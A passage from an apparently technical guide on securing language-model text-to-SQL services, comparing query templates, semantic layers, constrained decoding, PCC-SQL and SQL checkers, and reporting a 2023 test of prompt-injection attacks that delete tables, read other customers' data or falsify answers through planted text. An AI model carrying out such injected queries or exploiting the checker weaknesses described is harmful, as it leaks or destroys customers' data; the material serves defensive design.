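Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If the best match scores above a chosen threshold, the application accepts the request. An attacker may be able to craft a message that scores highly, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this tolerable because every request on the list is presumably safe to run.

That argument works only if the application runs the stored request. If a match instead lets the customer's own words through to a model that writes SQL, the model also receives any extra instructions in them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this weakness in topic classifiers, which approve or reject a whole message at once, so an attacker can get a forbidden request approved by putting it next to a permitted one. The threshold is also hard to set, because a high one turns away honest customers with unusual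 wording, while with a low one the application can confuse "orders I returned" with "orders I didn't return".

Commercial analytics assistants may offer verified queries, which are pairs of a question and an SQL query that staff have checked. If the assistant runs the checked query unchanged and only binds the values, it is using a template. If the model adapts the checked query as an example, the result is a generated query and deserves no more trust than other generated queries. A shop should find out which of the two a product does before it relies on its verified queries.

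Developers can also put templates in a connector server, a program that offers a model a list of tools. It can do this through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Each tool can be one fixed query, so the model sees a name, a description and some slots but cannot change the SQL. The server has to take the customer's identity from her login. If the customer number is a slot, the model fills it in, and customer 5 can again get customer 6's orders by asking for them. The server also must not offer a tool that runs any SQL it receives, because an attacker would target that tool.

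A connector server usually returns each tool's result to the model, including any planted text. Even a well-built server therefore does not follow the action-selector pattern by itself. To keep the pattern's protection, the application has to send the results directly to the customer's screen.

### Questions that no template answers

The price of this safety is that the service answers only the questions its developers foresaw.

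| Customer 5 asks | What the bookshop needs |
|---|---|
| What did I order in September? | `orders_between` |
| Which of my orders haven't shipped? | a template with a slot for status |
| Have I already bought a book by this author? | a template that joins orders with books |
| In which month did I spend the most? | a template that adds up prices by month |
| Do my parcels take longer before Christmas? | a template that few developers would think to write |

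Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the system will wrongly block honest requests that the developers did not think of. For a different application, an assistant that searches a user's files, they judge that fixed commands shift most of the work to designing the commands and lose most of the benefit of a language model. They reasoned through each case and did not measure how many real questions a set of templates covers.

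Template sets also grow quickly. Suppose the bookshop wants to list orders, count them or add up their cost, and to let customers filter by any combination of date, status, author and price. Four optional filters give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so three kinds of result need 48 templates. A fifth filter doubles that to 96. Optional slots bring the number down:

```sql
AND (:status IS NULL OR status = :status)
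```

This line has no effect when the model supplies no status, so one template covers all the combinations of filters. The developer must never treat `:me` this way, because if a login fault left the value empty, the condition would disappear and the query would return everyone's orders. Sort orders and groupings cannot be parameters, so supporting them multiplies the number of templates again. Beyond some point it is less work to let the model combine named measures and filters whose definitions are fixed, as a semantic layer does.

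The model can also choose the wrong template even when the set includes the right one. Suppose the shop has one template for orders by purchase date and another for orders by delivery date, and customer 5 asks what she got in September. Either template returns a list without an error, and she may not notice that a book is missing. The application can write a heading above the rows, such as "Orders placed from 1 to 30 September". Because the application takes the heading from the template and dates it used, the model cannot misdescribe the query. The list of templates should also include a "none of these" option, or the model will answer an unforeseen question with the nearest template.

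A shop can estimate the share of questions that get a right answer by multiplying three rates:

```
right answers = questions covered × right template chosen × right values filled in
```

As an invented example, if 70% of questions have a template, the model chooses the right one 95% of the time, and it then fills it in correctly 97% of the time, about 64.5% of all questions get a correct answer. Another 30% have no template, and the system should say that it can't answer them. The remaining 5.5% get a wrong answer that looks right. Adding templates covers more questions, but the model may choose the right template less often because the templates become more alike. The shop therefore needs to retest the whole set after each addition, using real customers' questions, including ones that the templates can't answer.

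Sending questions that no template covers to a model that writes its own SQL would give honest customers more answers. But an attacker could reach that model by asking such a question, so the whole service would be only as safe as this fallback.

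## Intermediate query languages between the model and the database

An intermediate query language is a middle option between fixed templates and free SQL. The model writes its request in a small language that covers only the data and operations the service offers, and a compiler, which is an ordinary program, translates the request into SQL. The model can combine the language's terms in ways no developer foresaw, but it cannot name a table, column or condition that the language leaves out.

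### One bookshop question

Suppose customer 5 asks how many books by each author she has bought this year. The bookshop's language has measures (figures the compiler knows how to calculate), dimensions (ways to split a figure into groups) and filters (conditions that narrow the rows). The model writes:

```json
{
  "measure": "books_bought",
  "dimension": "author",
  "filter": {"ordered_from": "2026-01-01"}
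}
```

The developer has defined each of these names in advance. In the bookshop one order holds one book, so `books_bought` counts orders and leaves out cancelled ones. `author` stands for a column in the books table, and another entry records how orders and books match. From these definitions the compiler produces:

```sql
SELECT books.author, COUNT(*) AS books_bought
FROM orders
JOIN books ON books.book_id = orders.book_id
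WHERE orders.status <> 'cancelled'
  AND orders.customer_id = :me
  AND orders.order_date >= :from
GROUP BY books.author;
```

The last line makes the database return one row per author. The model supplied three names and a date. The compiler added the join, the condition on cancelled orders and the condition on `:me`. The application binds `:me` from the login, as it does for a template.

A query in this language cannot return customer 6's address, because no measure or dimension refers to addresses and no filter accepts a customer number. It cannot delete an order, because the compiler only produces SELECT statements. If the model outputs "address" as the dimension, the compiler finds no such entry and rejects the query. Even an attacker who controls all of the model's output can get only figures about his own orders.

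A few definitions cover many questions. Five measures, six dimensions and four optional filters make 15 definitions, which allow 5 × 7 × 2⁴ = 560 kinds of request if each uses one measure and at most one dimension. If the shop records delivery dates, a measure for average delivery time and a dimension for the month are enough to answer customer 5's question about slow parcels before Christmas.

An intermediate query language built from business measures and dimensions with fixed definitions is called a semantic layer. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) gives each entry a description for the model to read and a separate field with the exact column expression for the compiler, so the model doesn't need to know where a figure is stored in the database.

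### Semantic layers and entity interfaces in current products

dbt Labs, which makes software for preparing data, sells a semantic layer whose engine, MetricFlow, plays the part of the compiler. According to Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, the model only has to break a question down into metrics (dbt's word for measures) and dimensions, and MetricFlow writes the query. Both work for dbt Labs. They claim that the query is guaranteed to be correct if the model picks the right metric and dimensions, which holds only as far as the definitions are correct.

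Snowflake, a cloud database company, stores the definitions inside the database as a semantic view. A query names the view and lists metrics, dimensions and an optional condition, much like the bookshop request. The database rejects combinations that make no sense. In an example from Snowflake's *Querying semantic views*, a query for the number of orders per customer, split by order date, returns an error because the count is defined per customer and each customer can have orders on many dates. An account needs permission only on the semantic view, not on the tables beneath it, so the shop can deny it direct access to the tables.

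A semantic view can still expose private data. One of Snowflake's examples lists customers' names with their order counts, which suits an analyst but would be a leak in a public chatbot. The bookshop has to leave out dimensions like customer name or restrict each customer to their own rows.

Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, a connector server for its databases, takes a related approach. The developer chooses which tables, views and stored procedures to expose as entities, often under other names and with only some of their fields. The model calls general tools, such as `read_records` and `aggregate_records`, on these entities, and a query builder produces the SQL.

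Microsoft deliberately left out natural language to SQL. Its documentation explains that models are not deterministic, so the same input can produce different output, and that complex queries are the most likely to contain subtle errors. Users most want a model to write these queries, which also need the closest scrutiny. In a March blog post, Microsoft (2026) called the practice "the SQL injection of the agentic age". The comparison partly fits, since both let an outsider's words shape a command. However, Microsoft's main argument concerns reliability, and a deterministic query builder blocks a forbidden request only if the developer has configured the permissions correctly.

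Developers should review the server's defaults before giving outsiders access. Its seven tools include ones that create, update and delete records, and every configured entity is available to the tools unless the developer excludes it. The sample command in the documentation grants all actions to anonymous users. A public bookshop should switch off the three writing tools and `execute_entity`, which runs stored procedures, unless it needs them. Because permissions are set by role and all customers share the same role, the shop also needs a policy that uses each customer's login to restrict which rows they can access.

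### Accuracy compared with free SQL

Vendors and system builders have run most of the comparisons between semantic layers and free text-to-SQL. Ganz and Perigaud tested 11 questions about a fictional insurance company, ACME, 20 times each. Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, tested his own compiler on 38 questions from the same benchmark, three times each. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), who work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer, used 100 questions about a retail dataset in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*.

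| Test | Model | Free SQL | With semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganz and Perigaud, original tables | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Ganz and Perigaud, original tables | GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Ganz and Perigaud, three added tables | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Ganz and Perigaud, three added tables | GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.1% | 100% |
| Ai, right in all three runs | GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3% | 97.4% |
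| Rumiantsau and Fokeev, definitions in the prompt only | three models | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% |

The 72.7% in the first two rows is 8 of 11 questions. The semantic layer answered those eight correctly in every run and failed the other three in every run, because they needed joins it could not express. Free SQL did better on those three, and GPT-5.3-Codex used it to answer them correctly every time. To close the gap, Ganz and Perigaud asked a language model to add as few tables as possible so that the layer could answer all 11 questions. It added three tables, and free SQL improved as well. The second pair of results therefore shows how well a layer can handle questions its designers already know, but is weak evidence of how well it would handle questions that customers think up later.

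Eleven questions is also a very small sample. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on the same questions for a competing product from Bodo. He gives dbt's best result as 98.2%, although dbt also reported 100% with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Ai's comparison best shows how the two designs fail. Across 114 runs, free SQL returned 29 wrong results without raising an error, while his system returned none and refused once. His model reads the question, then chooses from a short list of measures, relationships and operators that ordinary software has found for it. For example, the insurance database records policyholders and selling agents in one table and distinguishes them only by a code. A model writing free SQL can omit the code and mix the two groups. Ai's model picks "sold" or "holds" from the list, and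 the compiler always adds the matching code.

His design favours the compiler in several ways, most of which he acknowledges. He developed the compiler while looking at the benchmark, and gave it business definitions that the free SQL model did not receive, so the test cannot show how much of the benefit came from the compiler and how much from the definitions. He also removed six questions after seeing the outputs. With all 44 questions included, the score was 38 against 22, still a large gap. GPT-4o judged the cases that ordinary software could not settle.

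Rumiantsau and Fokeev instead put a 4-kilobyte document of definitions into the prompt and let the model write free SQL, without a compiler. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points, which suggests that much of the benefit of a semantic layer comes from writing the definitions down. But nearly a third of the answers were still wrong, and nothing blocked forbidden queries.

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) measured that second problem on synthetic car-dealer data. Models given exact metric definitions but no access policy unsurprisingly broke the row-level access rules on 35–47% of questions. When Pillai added the policy and software that checked each query, violations fell to zero, but the system used about five times as many tokens as direct text-to-SQL and took about 1.3 times as long. He scored the system with the same checks that corrected it, so zero was close to guaranteed. The useful finding is that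 accurate business definitions do not contain access rules. The bookshop's `books_bought` is safe only because the compiler also adds `:me`.

Writing these definitions takes work up front. Ai recommends a compiler when meanings are stable, many queries reuse them, and plausible wrong answers would be harmful. For a rarely used or lightly documented database, he thinks it may be better to put definitions in the prompt and let the model write SQL freely. A public service has less choice because it has reasons besides accuracy to restrict the model.

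### Constrained decoding

The compiler rejects a bad request after the model has written it. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing it at all, by blocking every next token that would break the rules. For the bookshop request, it works like this:

1. Software reads the text so far and works out the grammar state, meaning the kind of item that must come next. After `"dimension": "`, it must be the name of a dimension.
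2. The software lists the allowed set, here `author`, `title` and `order_month`.
3. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual. The software replaces the score of every token that cannot begin or continue an allowed name with minus infinity. This replacement is the mask.
4. The software chooses a token from the remaining scores, adds it to the text and returns to step 1.
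5. If the allowed set is empty, the software stops and returns a refusal.

With s(t) as the model's score for token t, the probabilities after the mask are:

```
P(t) = exp(s(t)) / Σ exp(s(u)), summed over all u in Allowed,  if t is in Allowed
P(t) = 0                                                       otherwise
```

Suppose an attacker has manipulated the model into favoring `address`, and each name is one token. The scores are 4 for `address`, 3 for `author` and 2 for `title`, which would give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% without a mask. The mask removes `address`, and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. Unlike a rule in the prompt, the mask makes the probability of `address` exactly zero, so the model cannot generate any query that contains it.

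Masks may weaken a model's reasoning. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite research in which strict output formats had this effect. They suggest letting the model reason freely about the question first, then having software produce the formal structure.

The bookshop's compiler should still check every name it receives. Ai's system gives the model an output format that lists only the options found for the current question. It also rejects any identifier the model invents. This check matters most when another company runs the model, because the shop cannot inspect the decoding.

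### PCC-SQL and rules about how a query uses a column

Constrained decoding can also restrict SQL itself, without a separate language or compiler. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes one such system, PCC-SQL. It is based on the idea that a column can be harmless in one part of a query and harmful in another. For example, a company may be willing to publish the average salary but not each person's salary. A rule that only permits or forbids the salary column must either block both queries or allow both.

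PCC-SQL therefore gives each column one of four policies and distinguishes four usage roles, which depend on where the column appears in the query.

| Column policy | SEL: in the output, grouping or sorting | JOIN: in a condition that matches tables | WHERE: in a filter | AGG: inside COUNT, SUM or AVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ConditionOnly | no | yes | yes | no |
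| AggregateOnly | no | no | no | yes |
| Hidden | no | no | no | no |

A query q is safe under a policy assignment P if the table permits every use of every column in it:

```
safe(q, P)  ⇔  for every (c, ρ) in cols(q):  perm(P(c), ρ) = true
```

Here `cols(q)` is the set of pairs of a column c and the role ρ in which the query uses it, P(c) is the column's policy, and `perm` looks up the answer in the table. While the model writes, a component called the state tracker works out the current role from the text so far. In the supported part of SQL, that text always determines the role. Whenever a column name is due, the software computes the allowed set from the tables in use at that point:

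```
Allowed = { c in the tables in use : perm(P(c), ρ) = true }
```

Suppose the policy marks `salary` as AggregateOnly. Directly after SELECT the role is SEL, so the mask removes `salary` and the model cannot list individual salaries. If the model writes `AVG(` instead, the role inside the bracket becomes AGG and `salary` returns to the allowed set. The model can then complete this query:

```sql
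SELECT AVG(salary) FROM employees;
```

Miyamoto and colleagues added column policies to Spider and BIRD, then tested PCC-SQL on them with three open models. These were Qwen 2.5 Coder with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek Coder with 6.7 billion. They compared PCC-SQL with four alternatives. Direct prompting states the policy in the prompt. Retry checks each query with software and asks the model to try again after a violation, up to three times. The two-step verifier has the model check its own query, following the design that Klisura and colleagues tested. IterGen, an existing decoding method, rolls back part of the query after a violation and tries again from there.

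Leakage is the share of all questions that end in a query that breaks the policy. Coverage is the share that end in a query that complies and runs without an error. On the Spider version, the two Qwen models gave these results:

| Method | Leakage, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Tokens per question, 7B | Leakage, 32B | Coverage, 32B | Tokens per question, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 30.7% | 50.1% | 525 | 4.8% | 25.8% | 499 |
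| Retry | 0.4% | 50.2% | 740 | 0% | 25.0% | 533 |
| Two-step verifier | 13.0% | 28.1% | 990 | 1.4% | 18.3% | 654 |
| IterGen | 2.3% | 55.8% | 539 | 2.5% | 56.6% | 538 |
| PCC-SQL | 0% | 88.7% | 521 | 0% | 80.6% | 532 |

PCC-SQL had 0% leakage with all three models on both benchmarks and used at most 10% more tokens than direct prompting. It also had 0% leakage on 19,624 questions from the benchmark Klisura and colleagues built, where the two-step verifier leaked on 13.5% with the 7B model. Coverage varied by model and fell to 49.0% for DeepSeek on the BIRD version.

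PCC-SQL's zero leakage is less impressive than the share of questions it can answer. Its mask makes violations impossible by construction, so a test could only have found a bug in the software. Retry already includes a program that detects violations, and a service could refuse any query that still failed this check after the last attempt. That would also bring leakage to zero if the program detected every violation, but the service would answer fewer questions than PCC-SQL. Of the questions whose usual query would break the policy, the 7B model found a permitted query for 88.0% with PCC-SQL and 3.1% with retry.

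The mask guarantees that a query obeys the column policy, but those replacement queries may not be useful. Someone who asks for a hidden email address may get a name instead, and coverage counts this as a success. Queries for permitted questions can also return wrong answers. Miyamoto and colleagues measured execution accuracy only on permitted questions. With the 32B model, it was 48.2% on the Spider version and 18.2% on the BIRD version, although PCC-SQL produced a compliant, working query for more than 80% of those questions on both.

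PCC-SQL was more accurate than direct prompting with the 32B model, largely because that model refused too many questions when it had only a prompt. It was less accurate than direct prompting with the two smaller models. Claude Opus 4.5 with retry reached 76.9% and 46.1% accuracy on the two benchmarks, but leaked on 0.5% and 5.0% of questions. PCC-SQL cannot run on Claude because it has to change the model's token scores, which the commercial interface did not allow. An organization may therefore have to choose between a weaker model with PCC-SQL's token mask and a stronger one whose queries it controls by other means.

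The method also does not support set operations such as UNION, common table expressions (named intermediate results), window functions or CASE expressions, though about 92% of the reference queries in the two benchmarks use none of these. The policies in the tests came from rules about column names and past usage, not from real organisations. The authors inspected 40 of them and judged 36 plausible and 4 borderline.

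For a public service, the larger gap is that PCC-SQL restricts columns but not rows. A query for customer 6's orders can use the same columns as one for customer 5's. The policy also checks each query separately and ignores group size, so it does not prevent inference leaks, such as an average salary computed over a group of one employee.

### The compiler as the code that must be right

With a compiler, the shop has to trust the compiler and its definitions instead of the model. If the bookshop's developer forgets the `:me` condition on `books_bought`, every request for that measure returns figures from all customers. Because the error is consistent, it is easier to find. The language allows only 560 kinds of request, so the shop can generate them all, run each as a test customer, and check the results for anyone else's data.

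Making a query's results correct takes more care than making the query safe. Suppose someone asks how many orders and how many reviews a book has, and the compiler joins the books, orders and reviews tables before counting. A book with three orders and four reviews then produces 3 × 4 = 12 rows, so both counts come out as 12. Ai's compiler avoids this by counting each measure separately and joining the totals afterwards. He found the same kind of mistake in two of the benchmark's expert-written reference answers.

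Ai also wrote a checker that parses the compiled SQL and looks for known faults. In a test, it flagged all nine deliberately broken queries and none of the four sound ones. But his system runs a query when the checker cannot decide whether it is safe, and he avoids calling the result certified. A public service should refuse such a query, even though users would lose some answers.

### Custom expressions

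Users soon want a figure that the language can't express, such as the average number of days between a customer's orders. Many products therefore allow custom expressions, which are pieces of SQL that the requester writes inside an otherwise structured request. If the bookshop's language had a field called `expression`, and the compiler pasted its text into the query, the model could put almost any SQL there and bypass the language's other restrictions.

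A query on a Snowflake semantic view can apply any aggregate function to a dimension, which creates metrics that nobody defined. Its filter can also contain a subquery (a query inside another query), which can read any Snowflake object that the account may use, including tables outside the semantic view. Snowflake says that Cortex Analyst, its question-answering product, does not generate semantic queries with subqueries. But according to Snowflake's *Routing Mode for Cortex Analyst*, the product falls back to standard SQL when semantic SQL is not enough. The fallback does not change permissions, so a shop still blocks the customers table if it gives the account access only to the semantic view.

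Extending the query language is a safer way to add flexibility than allowing SQL in it. The bookshop could allow expressions made up only of existing measure names, numbers and the four arithmetic operations. The compiler would parse each expression and build the SQL from the parsed parts, so no text from the model would reach the database as a command. Customer 5 could then ask for the share of her orders that she cancelled, which is one measure divided by another. A developer would still have to write a new measure for the average number of days between orders, because calculating it requires comparing rows with each other.

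## Checking and rewriting the SQL a model has written

SQL can express queries that the bookshop's query language could not, such as the average number of days between a customer's orders. To allow such queries, another design lets the model write any SQL and puts a checker between the model and the database. The checker is an ordinary program that parses each generated query, applies the access policy, and either rejects the query or passes on a safe version. It follows the same rules whatever the model writes, so it can serve as an enforcement point. Most of its weaknesses arise because it has to handle SQL, a far larger language than the one the bookshop's compiler accepts.

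Some companies already use this approach for SQL that their customers write. Trigger.dev's *How we give every user SQL access to a shared ClickHouse cluster* explains that the company's compiler limits each query to the customer's own organisation, because customers could leave out that condition if they had to write it themselves.

### From the model's text to a checked query

Suppose customer 5 asks which email address the shop has for her, and the model writes this:

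```sql
SELECT email FROM customers
```

The checker then works through seven steps:

1. It parses the text into a syntax tree, a structure that gives every part of the query a labelled place. This tree holds a SELECT statement with one output, the column `email`, and one source, the table `customers`. If the text does not parse, the checker rejects it.
2. It rejects anything except a single SELECT statement that only reads. It has to search the whole tree for this, because PostgreSQL allows a DELETE inside a query whose main statement is a SELECT.
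3. It looks up every table and column in the catalogue, the database's own list of what it contains, and rejects any that the service does not offer.
4. It compares every function with an allowlist of permitted functions.
5. It replaces each table that holds personal data with a version limited to the current customer.
6. It adds a cap on the number of rows, or lowers the model's own cap if that is too high.
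7. It prints the finished tree as new SQL and sends that to the database.

The database receives this query, and the application binds `:me` to 5 from the login:

```sql
SELECT customers.email
FROM (
  SELECT customer_id, name, email
  FROM public.customers
  WHERE customer_id = :me
) AS customers
LIMIT 100;
```

Printing the SQL from the tree matters because the checker has examined only the tree. Comments, odd spacing and anything else left out of the tree never reach the database. A checker that approves the tree and then forwards the model's original text loses this protection.

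The third step needs the catalogue because a tree contains only names. dbt Labs distinguishes parsing, which checks a query's syntax, from binding, which attaches the database's metadata to the tree so that software can identify what each part refers to. Without the catalogue, a checker cannot determine which columns an asterisk stands for, or which of two joined tables a column written only as `email` comes from.

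### Why the outer query cannot reach other customers' rows

Pedro and colleagues proposed this rewrite in 2023. Their program takes a list of sensitive tables, each with a condition, and replaces every mention of those tables with a nested query. They based it on how databases expand views, stored queries that other queries can read as if they were tables.

After the rewrite, the outer query reads the result of the inner query instead of the customers table. That result has one row, customer 5's. The outer query can filter, sort, count or join that row, but it can't bring back rows that the inner query left out, even if an attacker gets the model to add an outer condition that is always true. Giving the nested query the name `customers` lets the rest of the model's SQL work unchanged.

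This holds only if the checker replaces every mention of the table. A query can name `customers` again in a join, in a subquery or in the second half of a UNION, and one missed mention exposes the whole table.

Error messages can leak other customers' data. The database may test the outer condition before the inner one, since the order usually makes no difference to the result. If the outer condition causes an error on another customer's row, the message may quote a value from that row. The application should therefore not show database errors to the customer or the model. Row-level security and secure views apply similar filters inside the database, and some of them protect against this leak.

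Rewriting can make an answer wrong. Suppose customer 5 asks how many customers the shop has, and the model writes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers`. If the rewrite limits the query to her own rows, the count is 1, and the model's answer may be that she is the shop's only customer. The query breaks no rule and raises no error. The shop can reduce such mistakes by stating in the prompt that queries return only this customer's rows, or by printing "Based on your own account" above the result.

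### Requiring a condition instead of adding it

Some checkers let the model write the customer condition and then verify that it is present. Pillai's checker for car-dealer data requires the user's dealer condition to be present and not widened. If any check fails, the checker sends the model the list of failures and prompts it to correct the query or give up, for up to three revisions.

Verification is harder than it looks, because a condition can be present without having any effect. In this query, the model has included the customer number:

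```sql
SELECT order_id
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 5 OR status = 'delayed';
```

The query returns every customer's delayed orders. HeimdaLLM's *SQL*, part of the documentation for an open-source checker of generated SQL, describes how to catch such a query. The checker works down from the top of the WHERE condition and accepts the customer condition only if AND joins it to the rest at every level. An OR at any level makes the customer condition optional, so the checker does not accept it.

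Outer joins cause a similar problem. An outer join keeps the unmatched rows of one or both tables, so other customers' rows can appear in the result if the customer condition is part of the join. HeimdaLLM therefore bans outer joins. The nested rewrite needs neither rule, because it removes other customers' rows before any OR or join applies. A shop that writes its own checker will probably find rewriting easier to get right.

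### Matching words in the text

A sample project from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, connects to the database through a read-only role, which AWS calls the critical boundary. The sample also uses a filter that can block words such as INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE in users' messages. Searching text for forbidden words takes only a few lines of code, but AWS does not rely on it.

Filtering users' questions for forbidden words blocks harmless questions and misses harmful ones. A customer might ask how to update her address, or search for a book with "delete" in its title. Someone who wants to delete orders can ask to "remove" them, and the model will still write DELETE. Searching the generated SQL for these words works better, but it still cannot distinguish the DELETE command from the same word in a book title. Parsing the SQL into a syntax tree separates the two, because the command appears as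 a statement and the title as a text value.

Adding conditions as text fails too. Suppose the model writes a query for orders whose status is shipped or delayed, and the application appends the customer condition to the end:

```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders
WHERE status = 'shipped' OR status = 'delayed'
  AND customer_id = 5;
```

If software adds a customer filter by appending text to a query, `WHERE status = 'shipped' OR status = 'delayed'` becomes `WHERE status = 'shipped' OR status = 'delayed' AND customer_id = 5`. SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so this returns all shipped orders in the shop, plus customer 5's delayed ones. Software that edits the query's syntax tree avoids the error by applying the condition to the whole `OR` expression.

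### Where checkers fail

The most serious failures occur when the checker and the database read the same text differently. For example, PostgreSQL reads `"email"` as a column name, but MySQL by default reads it as text. A checker that follows MySQL's rules would find no column to check, and PostgreSQL would then return the email addresses. Printing the tree helps because the checker would print the value in single quotes, which both databases read as text. Using the database's own parser, or one written for that product and version, removes most of these differences.

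HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL* names the grammar and the parser as the main risks of the approach. It warns that dedicated attackers may find unknown flaws, and says the project relies on automated tests to make the software more robust over time.

Code that cleans up a model's SQL can also damage it. *DRL* (2026) describes a checker that strips prefixes from table names and keeps a single statement before running its other checks. During the evaluation, a bug in this clean-up code silently corrupted correct SQL. The paper recommends testing such code as strictly as the security checks.

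A common table expression, or named intermediate result, can have the same name as a real table. Suppose a subquery defines its own `customers`, and the checker then treats every mention of `customers` as harmless. If the query also mentions `customers` outside that subquery, the database reads the real table there, and the checker misses it. The checker can avoid this by tracking where each name is valid, as the database does. A simpler rule is to reject any query that gives a common table expression the name of a real table. The prefix `public.` in the rewritten query above prevents a different error, in which two schemas each have a `customers` table and the database picks the wrong one.

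A query can read a table through a view or function without naming the table. If the shop has a view called `recent_buyers` that takes names from the customers table, a checker that only looks for `customers` will let a query on that view through. A stored function can read or change any table its permissions allow. According to Lexega's *Known Limitations*, its analyser does not look inside Snowflake procedures written in JavaScript or Python, and it parses but does not analyse commands that a query assembles from text while it runs. A checker should refuse anything it cannot analyse, unless a developer has reviewed it.

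Allowlists limit the damage from all these gaps. An allowlist blocks a function introduced in a new version of the database until a developer permits it, whereas a denylist leaves it available to attackers until someone adds it to the list. Unkey's *Only SELECT Allowed*, the documentation for a service that lets customers query their analytics data, describes allowlists for both tables and functions. The service rejects any table not on the list, including the system tables that describe the database itself. By contrast, the rewriter that Pedro and colleagues built restricts only the sensitive tables a developer has listed, so a new table of payment details would stay open until someone added it.

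If a query can filter on a hidden column, one the user may not see, an attacker can learn its values by asking repeated questions and watching whether a row appears or disappears. HeimdaLLM checks the columns used in filters, joins, groupings and sort orders, and by default forbids any that the user may not select. The ConditionOnly policy in PCC-SQL, by contrast, explicitly allows hidden columns in filters.

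A row cap limits how much data leaves the database but not how much work the database does. Finding the 100 most expensive orders can still require reading every order. The cap can also cut an answer short, and the application should tell the user when that happens.

### Restricted grammars

A checker is easier to get right if it accepts less SQL. HeimdaLLM's grammar has no rules for writing data, locking rows or outer joins, so its parser rejects queries that contain them. A query can join tables only by equality between pairs of columns that the developer has listed. It cannot use `*` to select columns, but it can count rows with `COUNT(*)`. HeimdaLLM can repair some queries by removing forbidden columns or lowering the row limit.

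According to HeimdaLLM's *SQL Select Bifrost*, a developer can supply several validators, each with its own rules, and a query passes if any one of them accepts it. Adding a second validator can therefore only loosen the policy, though a developer might well expect it to add restrictions. HeimdaLLM's *FAQ* advises against using the software with production systems without a careful risk assessment until an independent security audit is complete.

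Products differ in how much SQL they allow. The open-source tool agent-sql rejects subqueries and common table expressions. Unkey accepts both, along with UNION and window functions, which calculate figures such as running totals across several rows. Allowing only a small part of SQL avoids the problem of reused names but rules out some reasonable questions. For example, listing the books that nobody has reviewed usually requires an outer join or a subquery, so a customer who asked for that list might be refused.

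### The 2023 test of four defences

Pedro and colleagues tested query rewriting and three other defences against the seven attacks they had designed. They added a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 to an existing bookshop application and loaded the application with data on 212,404 books and about two million reviews. All seven attacks worked on the unprotected version.

Only the chatbot used the read-only account, while the rest of the application kept its own connection with full access. The guard model was an injection detector that checked query results for planted instructions. Preloading put the customer's own data into the prompt before she asked anything, so the chatbot's model did not need to query it.

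| Attack | Read-only account | Query rewriting | Guard model | Preloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | stopped | no | no | no |
| Change another user's record | stopped | no | no | no |
| Read the whole users table | no | stopped | no | stopped |
| Delete a table despite a rule against writing | stopped | no | no | no |
| Read another user's data despite a rule against it | no | stopped | no | stopped |
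| Falsify answers through planted text | no | no | stopped | no |
| Change a user's email address through planted text | stopped | no | stopped | no |
| Average added time | negligible | 1.87 ms | about 0.4 s | 0.7 ms |

The read-only account and query rewriting together stopped six of the seven attacks and added less than two milliseconds. The seventh attack, falsifying answers, works through a legitimate query for reviews, so no SQL checker could stop it. Without the guard model, answers took 1.61 to 5.19 seconds on average, depending on the question, and the guard model added 8% to 20% to that time.

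This experiment is three years old, and its guard model results depend on a model that is now outdated. The results for the read-only account and query rewriting should hold up better, because they do not depend on how the model behaves. But the attacks did not include queries designed to confuse the rewriter, such as ones that reuse table names, so the test is stronger evidence for rewriting in general than for the specific program tested.

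Preloading removes the model's need to query customer data but not its ability to. The account behind the chatbot must also lose access to those tables, or an attacker can still ask for them. Long order histories would also take up many tokens, which raises the cost and slows the answers.

### Filtered tables prepared in advance

PAR Technology makes software for restaurants and lets its clients ask questions about their sales. *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* (Mondal, 2026) describes three layers of protection. The first puts a cryptographic signature on each request, the second checks the meaning of the question, and the third, which PAR calls Split-Plane SQL, isolates the data.

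Two clients can ask the same question and be entitled to different answers. In an example from PAR Technology, a franchise owner with two restaurants in Chicago who asks for last week's total sales should see $84,000, while a brand manager responsible for 200 restaurants should see $9.2 million.

The signature covers three identifiers, for the client organisation, the business and the individual user. If anyone changes one of them on the way, the signature no longer matches and the system rejects the request. Next, a language model compares the question with a list of supported measures and asks for clarification if it is vague. Ordinary software then uses the three identifiers to write common table expressions that contain only the permitted rows. The model that writes the SQL receives the names and columns of these filtered tables and nothing else. In the bookshop, the combined query would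 look like this:

```sql
-- written by ordinary software
WITH my_orders AS (
  SELECT order_id, order_date, status
  FROM orders
  WHERE customer_id = :me
)
-- written by the model
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM my_orders
WHERE status = 'shipped';
```

This design avoids one source of bugs because it does not have to find and replace table names in a finished query. But a manipulated model can still refer to tables it has not been shown, even though PAR claims that a fully manipulated one cannot. The database account must be able to read `orders`, or the first half of the query would fail. If the model guesses that name, which is easy, and writes `FROM orders` in the second half, the database will return everyone's orders. *DRL* makes the general point that limiting what the model sees does not limit what the database connection may read.

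PAR's account does not mention checking which tables the model's half of the query names. Parsing that half and rejecting any source other than the filtered tables would close the gap. The account also describes all three layers as deterministic, although the second relies on a language model.

PAR reports no exposure of one client's data to another in more than 50,000 production queries. This is useful evidence about ordinary use but weaker evidence for a public service, because PAR's users are business clients who could lose their accounts, and an exposure that nobody noticed would not be counted.

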